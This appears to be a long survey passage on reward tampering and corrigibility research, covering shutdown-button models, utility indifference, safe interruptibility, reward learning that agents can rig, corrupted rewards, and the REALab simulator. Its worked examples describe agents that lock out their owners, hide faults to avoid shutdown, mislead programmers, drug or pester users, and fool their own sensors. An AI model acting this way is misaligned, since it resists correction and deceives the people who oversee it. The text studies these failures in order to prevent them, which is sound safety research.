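The assumption that the reward function is uninformative can fail, because a user may know things about the world that the agent does not and may reveal them when correcting the agent. Suppose the user resets the parameters only when more diamonds are on the way. A change-considering agent could then alter its reward function and learn from the user's reaction whether more diamonds are coming. A change-ignoring agent has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it would never observe the later reward functions.

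If all three assumptions hold, a change-considering agent has no reason to influence its reward function, except possibly to preserve it. A change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the function at all, and this requires only that the function be private and state-based. Everitt and Hutter note that the three assumptions together make up the "modification independence" of the 2016 theorems. Stating them separately lets a designer see which one a system violates and what the agent could gain from the violation.

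Everitt and Hutter accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions, and recommend judging each case separately. Perfect privacy is probably impossible for a program stored on a physical computer, because someone may be able to read the file. A small violation may give the agent only a small motive, but that depends on the violation's consequences. In the gate example, a single visible parameter was worth 9 extra units of reward per step.

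The model also assumes that time is divided into steps the agent cannot alter. An agent that could alter them might get more reward by fitting more steps into periods when the reward is high. The model covers only agents that act in the same environment where their rewards are computed. Everitt and Hutter expect many of the results to hold in some form when an agent collects its data and learns from them in separate phases, but they leave this for later work.

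### Does the fix leave reinforcement learning behind?

In the 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter write that query access "brought the RL paradigm closer to the decision theoretic framework". In decision theory, an agent usually knows its own utility function and is uncertain only about the outcomes of its actions. In the same version, they write that, "perhaps surprisingly", the RL objective can be modified so that the agent loses its incentive to tamper.

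A commenter on an AI safety research forum found these two remarks incongruous. In the commenter's view, the algorithms in the paper were nearly pure decision theory, and people on the forum had discussed the idea in various forms for at least a decade. Some researchers had concentrated on decision theory precisely because a decision-theoretic agent can keep its goals stable when it reflects on itself. One of the paper's authors replied that they had not expected to surprise that community, but that many RL researchers found the result surprising. The commenter, who had first read the phrase as a claim of novelty, accepted this.

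The commenter was right about the history, since Schmidhuber, Omohundro and Dewey had all described agents that use their current objectives to judge changes to those objectives. The paper cites all three. Another reader worried that researchers kept solving the same set of problems, which might be a sign that the field was unhealthy.

Everitt replied that a main goal of several years' work had been to find out whether RL could be made safe, or safe artificial general intelligence would need a rather different framework. He thought one of the paper's most useful insights was that every tampering problem corresponds to an unwanted path in a causal influence diagram, and that basically all the solutions remove such a path. Earlier explanations were scattered over many papers with different formalisms, so it was hard to see which method solved which problem.

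The researcher Abram Demski had divided wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. In the discussion, Everitt equated the easy problem with reward-function tampering and the hard one with feedback tampering. He also matched the agent that uses its current reward function to Demski's "observation-utility agent", which is close to Dewey's observation-utility maximiser. Deceived sensors did not fit either of Demski's categories.

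Another objection was that the model separates actions that change the agent's goals too neatly from other actions. In a real machine, they would be a messy subset of the actions that affect the world. Everitt answered that the labels are only for the person analysing the system. The agent does not need to know which part of the environment is "the reward function", as long as it can query its current one. This defends the method well, because the new sum contains no labels. But the designer still has to connect the agent to the right program, and cannot check whether the function is private without deciding which parts of the world belong to it.

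Another commenter complained that the paper stayed too close to RL because it adds up separate rewards for each step. Such a sum does not naturally express many kinds of preference, such as preferences about what the whole world should be like. Another example is Armstrong's agent that must never choose action B, because its utility depends on an entire endless history.

Whether an agent that uses its current reward function is still an RL agent depends partly on the definition. It isn't one if RL means maximising the reward received, since it would choose the same actions if nobody ever sent it a reward, provided it could still query the function. In this strict sense, the commenter who called the result nearly pure decision theory was right. But the agent still learns from experience how the world works and scores one state at a time. Its user can also revise its objective at any step,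 whereas decision theory normally assumes a single fixed utility function.

Everitt and Hutter describe the remaining design choices in decision-theoretic terms. A decision rule combines a utility function with an outcome principle, which specifies how probable each outcome is under each plan. Replacing Θₜ with Θₖ changes the utility function. The outcome principle determines whether the agent expects its later actions to follow Θₖ or whichever reward function is in force at the time. A designer can choose the two independently, so two agents with the same current reward function can react very differently when a user tries to correct that function.

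## 2015–2021: The cost in correction and learning

Omohundro's argument for goal preservation holds even if the goal is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's utility function counts parcels left at any door, and the owner wants to change it to count only parcels left at the right door. If nobody changes the function, the robot expects to leave six parcels in its ten steps. After the change, it would spend time checking addresses and leave only four. Instead, it can spend one step locking the owner out and deliver on the other nine, leaving an expected 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 parcels. Since 5.4 is more than 4, it locks the owner out. It does this even if it understands what the owner wants, because its utility function counts only parcels left at doors.

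In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the property this robot lacks. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It lets them change it or switch it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too. Soares and colleagues argue that almost any utility function gives a capable agent reasons to break these conditions. In an extreme case, an agent could pursue the intended goal only until it was powerful enough to prevent correction, and then switch to a goal of its own.

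Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with penalties for deception in its utility function would still gain from misleading its programmers. They expect it to search for ways to influence the programmers' beliefs that the penalties' definition of deception does not cover. They consider it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare using these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

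### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues study the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The designer has a utility function N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a utility function S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent

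- shuts down if someone presses the button,
- has no reason to prevent a press,
- has no reason to cause one,
- builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and
- otherwise maximises N.

Nayebi (2026) still uses these five conditions to define corrigibility.

The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if someone does. The result depends on c, the utility S gives for shutting down. If normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, an agent that does nothing to influence them expects a utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c.

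The agent could instead hide a fault. Suppose this lowers the probability of a button press to 0.1 but takes effort that reduces the value of normal work to 9. Hiding the fault is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so it is the better choice if c is below 7.75. The agent could also do something alarming. If this raises the probability to 0.9 and takes the same effort, it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, so it is the better choice if c is above 10.25. An agent that values shutdown too highly might therefore do harm on purpose to make people press the button.

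*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) considers this danger less serious and defends building systems that want to be shut down. Such a system would press its own off-button if it had access to it.

In the example, setting c to 10 removes both incentives, but only while normal work is worth 10. If the agent won a lottery and could then expect 100 from continuing, it would resist shutdown again. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a technique of Armstrong's called utility indifference, which adjusts the value of shutdown to the agent's circumstances. After a press, the agent receives S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

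f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The correction, f, adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal work and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so it will not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down on command, because by then f is fixed and its next actions affect only the shutdown utility, S.

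This agent chooses its first action exactly as if nobody would ever press the button, which leads to two failures. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the button takes a little extra work, the agent will not do it, however much damage the machines could do after someone pressed it.

The other failure is that the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it is unlucky. Suppose N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its own button might instead commit itself to behaving destructively after any bad outcome,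 so that the programmers press it.

Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They expect the problem with the machinery to be harder to fix, because the compensation causes it. They conclude that none of the proposals meets all five conditions.

### Planning with or without the change

Soares and colleagues try to prevent resistance to correction by changing what the agent values, while Everitt and Hutter change how the agent predicts its own later actions. Their change-considering and change-ignoring agents both score later states with the present reward function, R(Sₜ; Θₖ), and differ only in these predictions.

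The change-considering agent, which corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016, predicts that each later action will be the best one according to the reward function in force at that time. It plans backwards. It works out what it would do at the last step in every possible state and under every possible reward function, and then does the same for each earlier step. In the causal influence diagram, this leaves the path

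A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

Since Θ₁ scores the state S₃, the agent has an incentive to ensure that its next action serves Θ₁, which it can do by keeping the reward function unchanged. According to Claim 6 in the paper, the agent can have no other incentive to influence the reward function under the three assumptions about it.

The change-ignoring agent leaves the next reward function out of its predictions. According to Claim 7, which needs only the first two assumptions, the agent therefore has no reason to influence its reward function. Its predictions will be wrong if the function changes, because its later actions will then follow the new function.

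In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the initial function rewards rocks and penalises the diamond, and the user corrects the function when the agent crosses the user's tile. Suppose an episode has 40 steps. The shortest route to gather the two rocks takes 10 steps and crosses this tile, while a detour around the user takes 12.

The change-considering agent foresees that after a correction it would gather the diamond instead. If the diamond were in the goal area after 15 steps, the initial function would give −1 for each of the remaining 25 steps, a total of −25. The detour scores 28 × 2 = 56, so the agent avoids the user.

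The change-ignoring agent expects to keep gathering rocks whichever route it takes. It values the short route at 30 × 2 = 60 and the detour at 56, so it crosses the tile. The user then corrects it, and from then on it tries to bring in the diamond.

Neither agent makes a detour to alter the parameters, but the change-ignoring agent does not seek corrections either. If the user's tile were two steps off the shortest route, the agent would not visit it, and the mistake would remain until the user came to the agent.

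### Safe interruptibility

Everitt and Hutter took the idea of ignoring changes from earlier work on interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, and it receives 0. If we ignore the time spent walking outside, the robot comes to expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 from each trip. Since this is less than 0.6, it learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the boxes outside more important. Orseau and Armstrong warn that a learning agent might similarly discover that it can disable the stop button.

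"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than part of its environment. When the operator presses the button, a separate interruption policy, such as "stop moving", chooses the agent's actions for a while. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. At first, the button must sometimes fail, because otherwise the agent might never explore the places where people interrupt it. The designer then raises the probability that a press works towards 1 over time.

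One of their examples shows how this reduces the agent's reward. The agent has two states and values each step's reward half as much as the previous step's. It can stay in the safe state for 0.9 per step, or move to the other state and receive 1 per step. An operator can interrupt it in the second state, which sends it back with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If interruptions occur at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that plans for interruptions will stay in the safe state forever. A safely interruptible agent learns to keep moving to the second state and lets the operator interrupt it, although it would collect more reward by staying.

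Orseau and Armstrong prove that some common learning algorithms already have this property and that others need only a small change. They also prove it for a theoretical agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is evidence against the view that sufficiently intelligent agents must resist interruption.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where several of the researchers behind *Corrigibility* worked, presented the result as a new approach to that problem in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). But the result solves a narrower problem, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct and that the operator only needs to stop the agent temporarily. Everitt and Hutter add that the definition describes how the agent behaves after learning but does not make its incentives explicit. Their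 own diagrams show these incentives, and cover changes to the reward function as well as interruptions.

### What an agent loses by ignoring change

An agent that ignores future changes to its objective has no reason to prepare for them. Everitt and Hutter warn that it may put itself in a position where it cannot achieve a new objective. In their grid, the agent can push objects but cannot pull them. While gathering rocks, it may push a diamond that is in its way into a corner, which carries no penalty under the initial function. If the user then corrects the function, the agent will aim to collect the diamond but be unable to get it out.

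Orseau and Armstrong describe a similar problem with scheduled interruptions. If an operator stops a robot at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand. A robot that plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to do so. They suggest scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong applied utility indifference to changes of objective, with similar results. When his agent's utility function changes from u to v, its new utility is

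v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails).

The last two terms compensate the agent for the change, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing it. Until the change, the agent maximises u as if u would last forever. Suppose it can deliver five parcels today or wait and deliver six tomorrow, but the owner will give it a different job overnight. It will wait for the sixth parcel and then deliver none. Armstrong also points out that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this a feature of the method, because indifference requires it, but accepts that it may be undesirable.

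A change-ignoring agent may also damage itself. In the grid, it would walk over a parameter tile if the shortest route crossed it, and accidentally change its own reward function. The Mars rover of the 2016 paper takes the same kind of risk with its computer. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

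### Learning the intended reward function

An agent would have a reason both to accept corrections and to prepare for them if it treated them as evidence about an objective it had been trying to achieve all along. Everitt and Hutter call one version of this direct learning. The agent maximises the intended reward function Θ∗, which it does not know, and learns about it from the user's data D, such as instructions, demonstrations or ratings. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

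P(Θ∗ | D) ∝ P(Θ∗) · P(D | Θ∗).

P(Θ∗) is the agent's prior, and P(D | Θ∗) is the likelihood, the probability that a user with objective Θ∗ would provide data D, given what the agent has done and seen. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 method that Everitt and Hutter include in this group, the agent infers a person's objective from the person's actions.

Like Dewey's value learners, the agent must score each possible future by what it would have learned in that future, or it would be change-ignoring again.

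The agent cannot tamper with Θ∗, which is a fact about what the user wants, not a program. It can influence the data, but Everitt and Hutter show that its only possible reason to do so is to make the data more informative about Θ∗. This result requires versions of their earlier assumptions, namely that the data affects the world only through the agent, that the intended reward does not depend on the data, and that the data reveals nothing else about how the world works. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond.

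### How an agent can steer what it learns

This protection depends on treating the objective as a fact that the agent cannot change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose learning rule breaks this condition. The agent has to choose a career in a small grid that contains some money, a stethoscope and two parents. It considers two hypotheses. If it should be a banker, the money is worth 10, and if it should be a doctor, the stethoscope is worth 1. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, both hypotheses keep a probability of 0.5.

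Suppose the agent already knows that both parents would say "doctor". It can ask the father and then fetch the stethoscope, which takes three steps and is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Going straight to the money without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent therefore doesn't ask, because not asking keeps the probability of the more rewarding hypothesis at 0.5.

To remove the gain, the designer can define the right career as the one the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. The agent's behaviour cannot change what she would have said in that case. The agent knows she would have said "doctor", so it gives the banker hypothesis a probability of 0 whether or not it asks. Going to the money is now worth −0.1 and fetching the stethoscope at once is worth 0.9, so the agent fetches the stethoscope.

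Armstrong and colleagues trained agents with the original rule and with this counterfactual rule, 1,000 times in each of four situations. The table shows the value of the best behaviour under each rule, assuming the mother's answer is correct.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Original rule | Counterfactual rule |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
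| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: expects 4.9, gets −0.1 | Fetches the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently of the other | Asks the father, who is closer: expects 5.2, gets 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first situation, the agent with the original rule walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its rule counts the answer only if she gives it.

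### Conditions for learning that an agent cannot steer

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about which environment it is in. Let h be the agent's history, R a reward function and μ a possible environment. The condition is that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

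where the sum is over all environments the agent considers possible. The agent's actions can affect what it finds out, but P(R | μ) does not depend on them.

They also define a weaker condition. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy does not affect the average reward function it expects to end up with. This resembles Armstrong's earlier rule of conservation of expected ethics. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in part. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour.

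Whether a rule meets these conditions also depends on the agent's beliefs. The original career rule is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because either answer then reveals the same fact. If their answers are independent and equally likely, the rule is unriggable, but the agent can still affect the result by choosing whom to ask. The rule is riggable if the agent knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", because choosing a parent then means choosing a career.

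A riggable process can lead the agent to choose an action that is sure to lose reward. In a version of the example without the grid, becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1, and the agent knows that only the mother will say "banker". Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The agent still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father, although under either function alone, asking the father would give more reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some reassignment of its reward functions.

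An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the function that rewards a white win and the one that rewards a black win each still have a probability of 0.5. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

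### Counterfactual reward functions

The counterfactual rule can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of instructions in an envelope. If an agent's objective is the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent cannot change that objective. If its objective is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. If its objective is what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its message isn't evidence of what that person would have written.

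Everitt and Hutter describe the same method with a fixed safe policy, which the designer chooses so that it has little influence on the user. The agent predicts the states that its real actions will produce, and scores them with the reward function that the user would have provided if the safe policy had chosen its actions. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the safe policy might go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

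Both kinds of learner can plan for several possible objectives at once. A learner that thinks diamonds might matter therefore has a reason not to push a diamond into a corner, which a change-ignoring agent lacks.

### Where learning can fail

A direct learner depends on its likelihood function, which the designer has to supply because the agent never observes Θ∗ and so cannot learn the function from experience. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to rocks being the intended objective and 0.1 to diamonds, and the user says "diamonds". If the designer specified that users name the right objective 99 times out of 100, the probability of diamonds rises from 0.1 to about 0.92. If the designer specified that the user's remarks are random, the probability stays at 0.1 and the agent keeps gathering rocks.

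A common assumption is that people usually choose actions that serve their goals. Everitt and Hutter object that this does not hold for data the agent has tampered with. A drugged or frightened user may say things that have little to do with what they want.

Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about utility does not make an agent corrigible. In a deliberately simple example, the programmers tell the agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging them. It is open to learning what satisfies people, but the programmers' mistake was telling it to maximise satisfaction, and it has no reason to doubt that instruction.

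The designer doesn't need to give counterfactual learners a likelihood function if they can learn how the user makes corrections, and if the user would behave the same way in the hypothetical case. But Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. This is a serious weakness because people often notice a mistake only when they see its consequences. For example, a user might add a penalty for broken vases after the agent breaks one. If the safe policy would not have broken a vase, the user would have had no reason to add the penalty, so the agent may ignore it.

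A learner that cannot steer its conclusions may still have an incentive to reach them faster. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user about their preferences. The conditions for uninfluenceable learning allow this because they concern what the agent concludes, not how it gets its evidence. Both methods can also require a lot of computation.

Uninfluenceable learning also conflicts with corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designer therefore has to settle the learning rule in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If the rule is wrong, the agent has the same reason to protect it as the delivery robot has to protect its parcel count.

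Everitt and Hutter propose combining the two approaches. Their agent uses an uninfluenceable process to learn its objective, but plans as if nobody will change that process. It can prepare for what it might learn and has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can install a process that always returns the currently implemented reward function. The agent then becomes an ordinary change-ignoring agent, which has no reason to resist the user's edits to its reward function.

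Everitt and Hutter argue for this combination in principle but do not test it. The agent would still be change-ignoring about its learning process, so it would not protect that process from accidental damage or prepare for its replacement. The user would also have to notice that the learning had gone wrong and install a new process in time.

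## 2017–2025: Deceived sensors and influenced feedback

The delivery robot can still tape a picture of a parcel over its scanner even if it judges every plan by its current reward function. If the function scores customers' ratings instead of scanner readings, the robot can pester customers until they give it the top rating. In both cases, the robot fails at its job without changing the reward function.

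Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. Some keep the fixed function but change what it evaluates, so that false readings no longer count as success. Others keep ordinary reinforcement learning and change how the agent gets its feedback.

### Easy and hard wireheading

Abram Demski's forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem, which Everitt equated with reward-function tampering, is that an RL agent has an incentive to hack whatever delivers its reward. Judging plans by the current utility function solves the easy problem.

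The hard problem arises when the agent should do what a person wants but nobody can write down what that is as a function. The designer then has to define how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. For example, freezing the utility function of the robot that pesters its customers doesn't help, because the function refers to the ratings. If the ratings also train the reward function, the pestering is feedback tampering, Everitt's counterpart to the hard problem.

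Demski later divided the delusion box problem into an easy and a hard problem in the same way. In the easy problem, the agent has an accurate model of the world. Its utility function can refer to that model, so the agent will know that the box's images are false. But no model of the real world is perfect, so the hard problem is to keep an agent out of delusion boxes that it does not recognise.

An easy problem can also turn into a hard one if the agent can't compute its utility function. In Demski's example, an AI should do whatever an ideal version of human society would decide, but it can only estimate what that is. The ideal society might simulate the real world, including a copy of the AI, to help it decide. If the copy could break out and take over the deliberations, the AI could make its goals easier to satisfy. Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its actions have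 on its estimate of its utility function, as a change-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward function.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and Hutter define input tampering as an agent changing the relationship between the reward function's observations and the task-relevant features of the world beyond the range the designer intended. Some variation in this relationship is normal. For instance, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the picture changes whenever the agent turns its head. The definition has to refer to task-relevant features because a camera with a photograph taped in front of it still correctly shows what is in front of it. As a real example of tampering, Everitt and Hutter suggest that people invent virtual reality headsets partly to fool their own reward functions.

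In their model, the observation at step t is

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Φₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Φₜ describes the condition of the sensors. The causal influence diagram then contains the path A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → R₂, so the agent may be able to raise its reward by changing its sensors.

They illustrate this with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds world. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area in the latest picture. When the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view. The fakes are like small pictures taped to the lens, so they follow the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The grid contains only one real diamond, so without fakes the count can be at most 1. If the agent fills its view with four fakes and then goes to where it can see only the goal area,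 the count is 4.

An agent that tampers by putting four fakes on its lens can no longer see the grid, so it has some reason to keep the lens clear, like Hibbard's agent that lost track of the bit it was betting on. That reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera, since the agent can then cover that camera and keep its own view.

### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that receives only the latest picture gives the same score to a fake diamond and a real one. If it receives the agent's whole history of actions and observations, its score can depend on whether the agent stepped on the tile that creates fakes.

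According to Everitt and Hutter's Claim 11, a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A full history shows whether the agent has followed that policy at every step, so the function can be designed to reward the agent only if it has. In the grid, such a function would reward the agent for taking one step up and one step right, and then stopping.

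This proves only that such a function exists. A function that rewards a single policy is of little use, because a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. A useful function has to identify success however the agent achieves it. For the delivery robot, it would have to determine from a log of scanner readings and motor commands whether a parcel had arrived or the robot had covered the scanner. The designer therefore has to interpret the log correctly instead of protecting the scanner.

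A history-based reward function also doesn't deter the agent from replacing it, because it can't lower the agent's reward once replaced. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with current-reward-function optimisation or another of their methods for preventing reward-function tampering.

### Rewarding beliefs

Their other remedy builds on Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. An agent that plans with a model usually summarises its history in a belief state Bₜ, which may be a list of probabilities for possible states of the world or the internal numbers of a neural network. The summary is complete if it predicts future observations under any policy as well as the full history does. The designer applies the reward function to the belief state, giving the reward R(Bₜ; Θ), where Θ is the reward function's parameter.

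In the grid, an agent with a good model and four fakes on its lens still believes that the real diamond is outside the goal area, so its reward is 0. Everitt and Hutter explain that a model trained only to predict pictures would keep track of the real diamond because the agent can clear its lens at any time, and what it sees afterwards depends on where the real diamond is. If the agent could never clear its lens, the real diamond would not affect any future picture, and the model could predict pictures without representing it.

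Tampering or further training can also change the predictive model, and the same belief state may then mean something different. According to Claim 12, a change-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its model. It could resist training that would improve its predictions, but it could also accept a new model if someone adjusted the reward function to match. According to Claim 13, a change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its model if the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

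Claim 13's solution to input tampering works only if the reward function interprets belief states correctly. Suppose the designer trains a classifier to recognise "parcel delivered" in the robot's belief state. A robot that searches through many plans may find one that doesn't deliver the parcel but leads to a belief state the classifier wrongly accepts. The robot's own predictions are still accurate, so this failure is not input tampering.

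A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based function can express any task that a belief-based one can. But the belief state is shorter and still contains everything the agent uses to plan. Everitt and Hutter leave it to future experiments to show which kind of function is easier to design or train.

### Learning what counts as a bridge

*Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a difficulty with training such a function from examples. Suppose people want a system to build bridges, so they train a classifier on camera images of successful and unsuccessful attempts. The system can fool the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The trainers can add examples of this trick labelled as failures, but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays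 fixed.

A classifier that works on the system's model of the world should do better. It can reject a new trick because the plan doesn't involve building a bridge. If the model changes, the trainers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

However, someone had to label those examples. The concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" therefore fits the training data at least as well as "bridge-building" does, and fits better if the labellers made any mistakes. More examples can't rule out the wrong concept, because an example that distinguished the two would need to be labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building. One reader worried that such a system might learn to create anything that gets people to apply the label, including stimuli that manipulate them.

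Demski tentatively suggests asking people about imaginary examples where the two concepts differ, such as a world that contains bridges but nobody to label them. But people could judge such an example only if the system could explain its model in terms they understood. That is itself a hard problem, and it closely resembles the difficulty of interpreting belief states.

### Learning from rewards that may be false

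Others have kept reward as the agent's source of information and asked what an agent can learn when some of it is false. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues introduced the corrupt reward Markov decision process, in which each state s has a true reward R*(s) and a corruption function C_s. The agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(R*(s)).

C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the state where the household robot stands in the shower, and leaves the reward unchanged in a state with a working sensor. The model also covers faulty reward functions, as in a boat-racing game where an agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while it lost every race.

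They showed that no agent can do well in every environment if the reward can be corrupted in any way. For every environment with true reward R*(s), there is another with true reward 1 − R*(s), in which a different corruption produces the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

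An ordinary RL agent is especially vulnerable because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a state falsely shows a high reward, the agent gets no evidence from other states that could correct the error. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while in another. For example, the household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is valuable.

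Suppose that at most q states corrupt the agent's observations and that the agent can reach every state. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn the true reward of any state about which it receives reports from

- at least one state that the designer knows to be safe, or
- more than 2q different states.

With q = 2, five reports are enough. At least three must be correct, and correct reports always agree, so the majority is right. If every state meets one of these conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward has an average regret per step that falls to zero over time.

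Ordinary reward satisfies the conditions only if there is no corruption. Stories do better because an agent can hear a story about any situation almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations also do better when the agent receives them in a safe laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning lies in between, because a person's actions mainly give information about states that the person can soon reach.

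Some researchers argued that this method is immune to corruption because the agent uses what it sees only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues gave a counterexample with two states. In one state, the agent always sees the person choose the action that tends to keep them there. Either the person likes this state, or the agent's sensors misreport an attempt to leave. Both explanations predict the same observations, so an agent that considers faulty sensors less likely will stay there forever, even if the person wants to leave.

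The majority rule assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This is plausible for a broken sensor, but a person with a mistaken view of showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so more reports will not correct the mistake.

When richer feedback is not available, Everitt and colleagues suggest adding randomness. Their quantilising agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If most of the high-reward states are honest, it will probably pick one of them. Under the simplifying assumptions of their earlier results, and with the best threshold, the average regret per step is at most

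1 − (1 − √(q/n))²,

where n is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. With ten states and two corrupt ones, it is about 0.69, compared with the 0.9 that the other agents can lose. The agent therefore needs corruption to be rare, and it deliberately forgoes the highest observed reward.

### A simulator with a movable reward signal

Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, so they can't show whether an agent would tamper with its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator without such a channel. Each reward is stored as the distance between two blocks in the same world as the agent, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks.

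The simulator records a new value by positioning the "offset" block relative to the original location of the "base" block, and reads the value by measuring the current distance between the two. If the agent pushes the offset block, the error lasts only until the simulator records the next value, but if it pushes the base block, every later reading is wrong by the same amount.

The blocks represent any source of feedback that an agent can influence. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant could get the user addicted to games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, and so raise its ratings. The simulator measures such effects by scoring agents on a true reward that they do not receive.

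### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use this simulator to test a method that changes the feedback in two ways. First, a supervisor rates actions by their expected long-term consequences. This rating, δ(s, k), is the supervisor's approval of action k in state s. Because it already takes the future into account, the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest rating at each step. Second, the agent asks about one action and takes another:

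1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy π. It independently draws a query k from the same policy.
2. It takes action a, which leads to state s′.
3. It receives the supervisor's rating of k, which tampering may have altered: d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
4. It updates the policy's parameters θ by the rule θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

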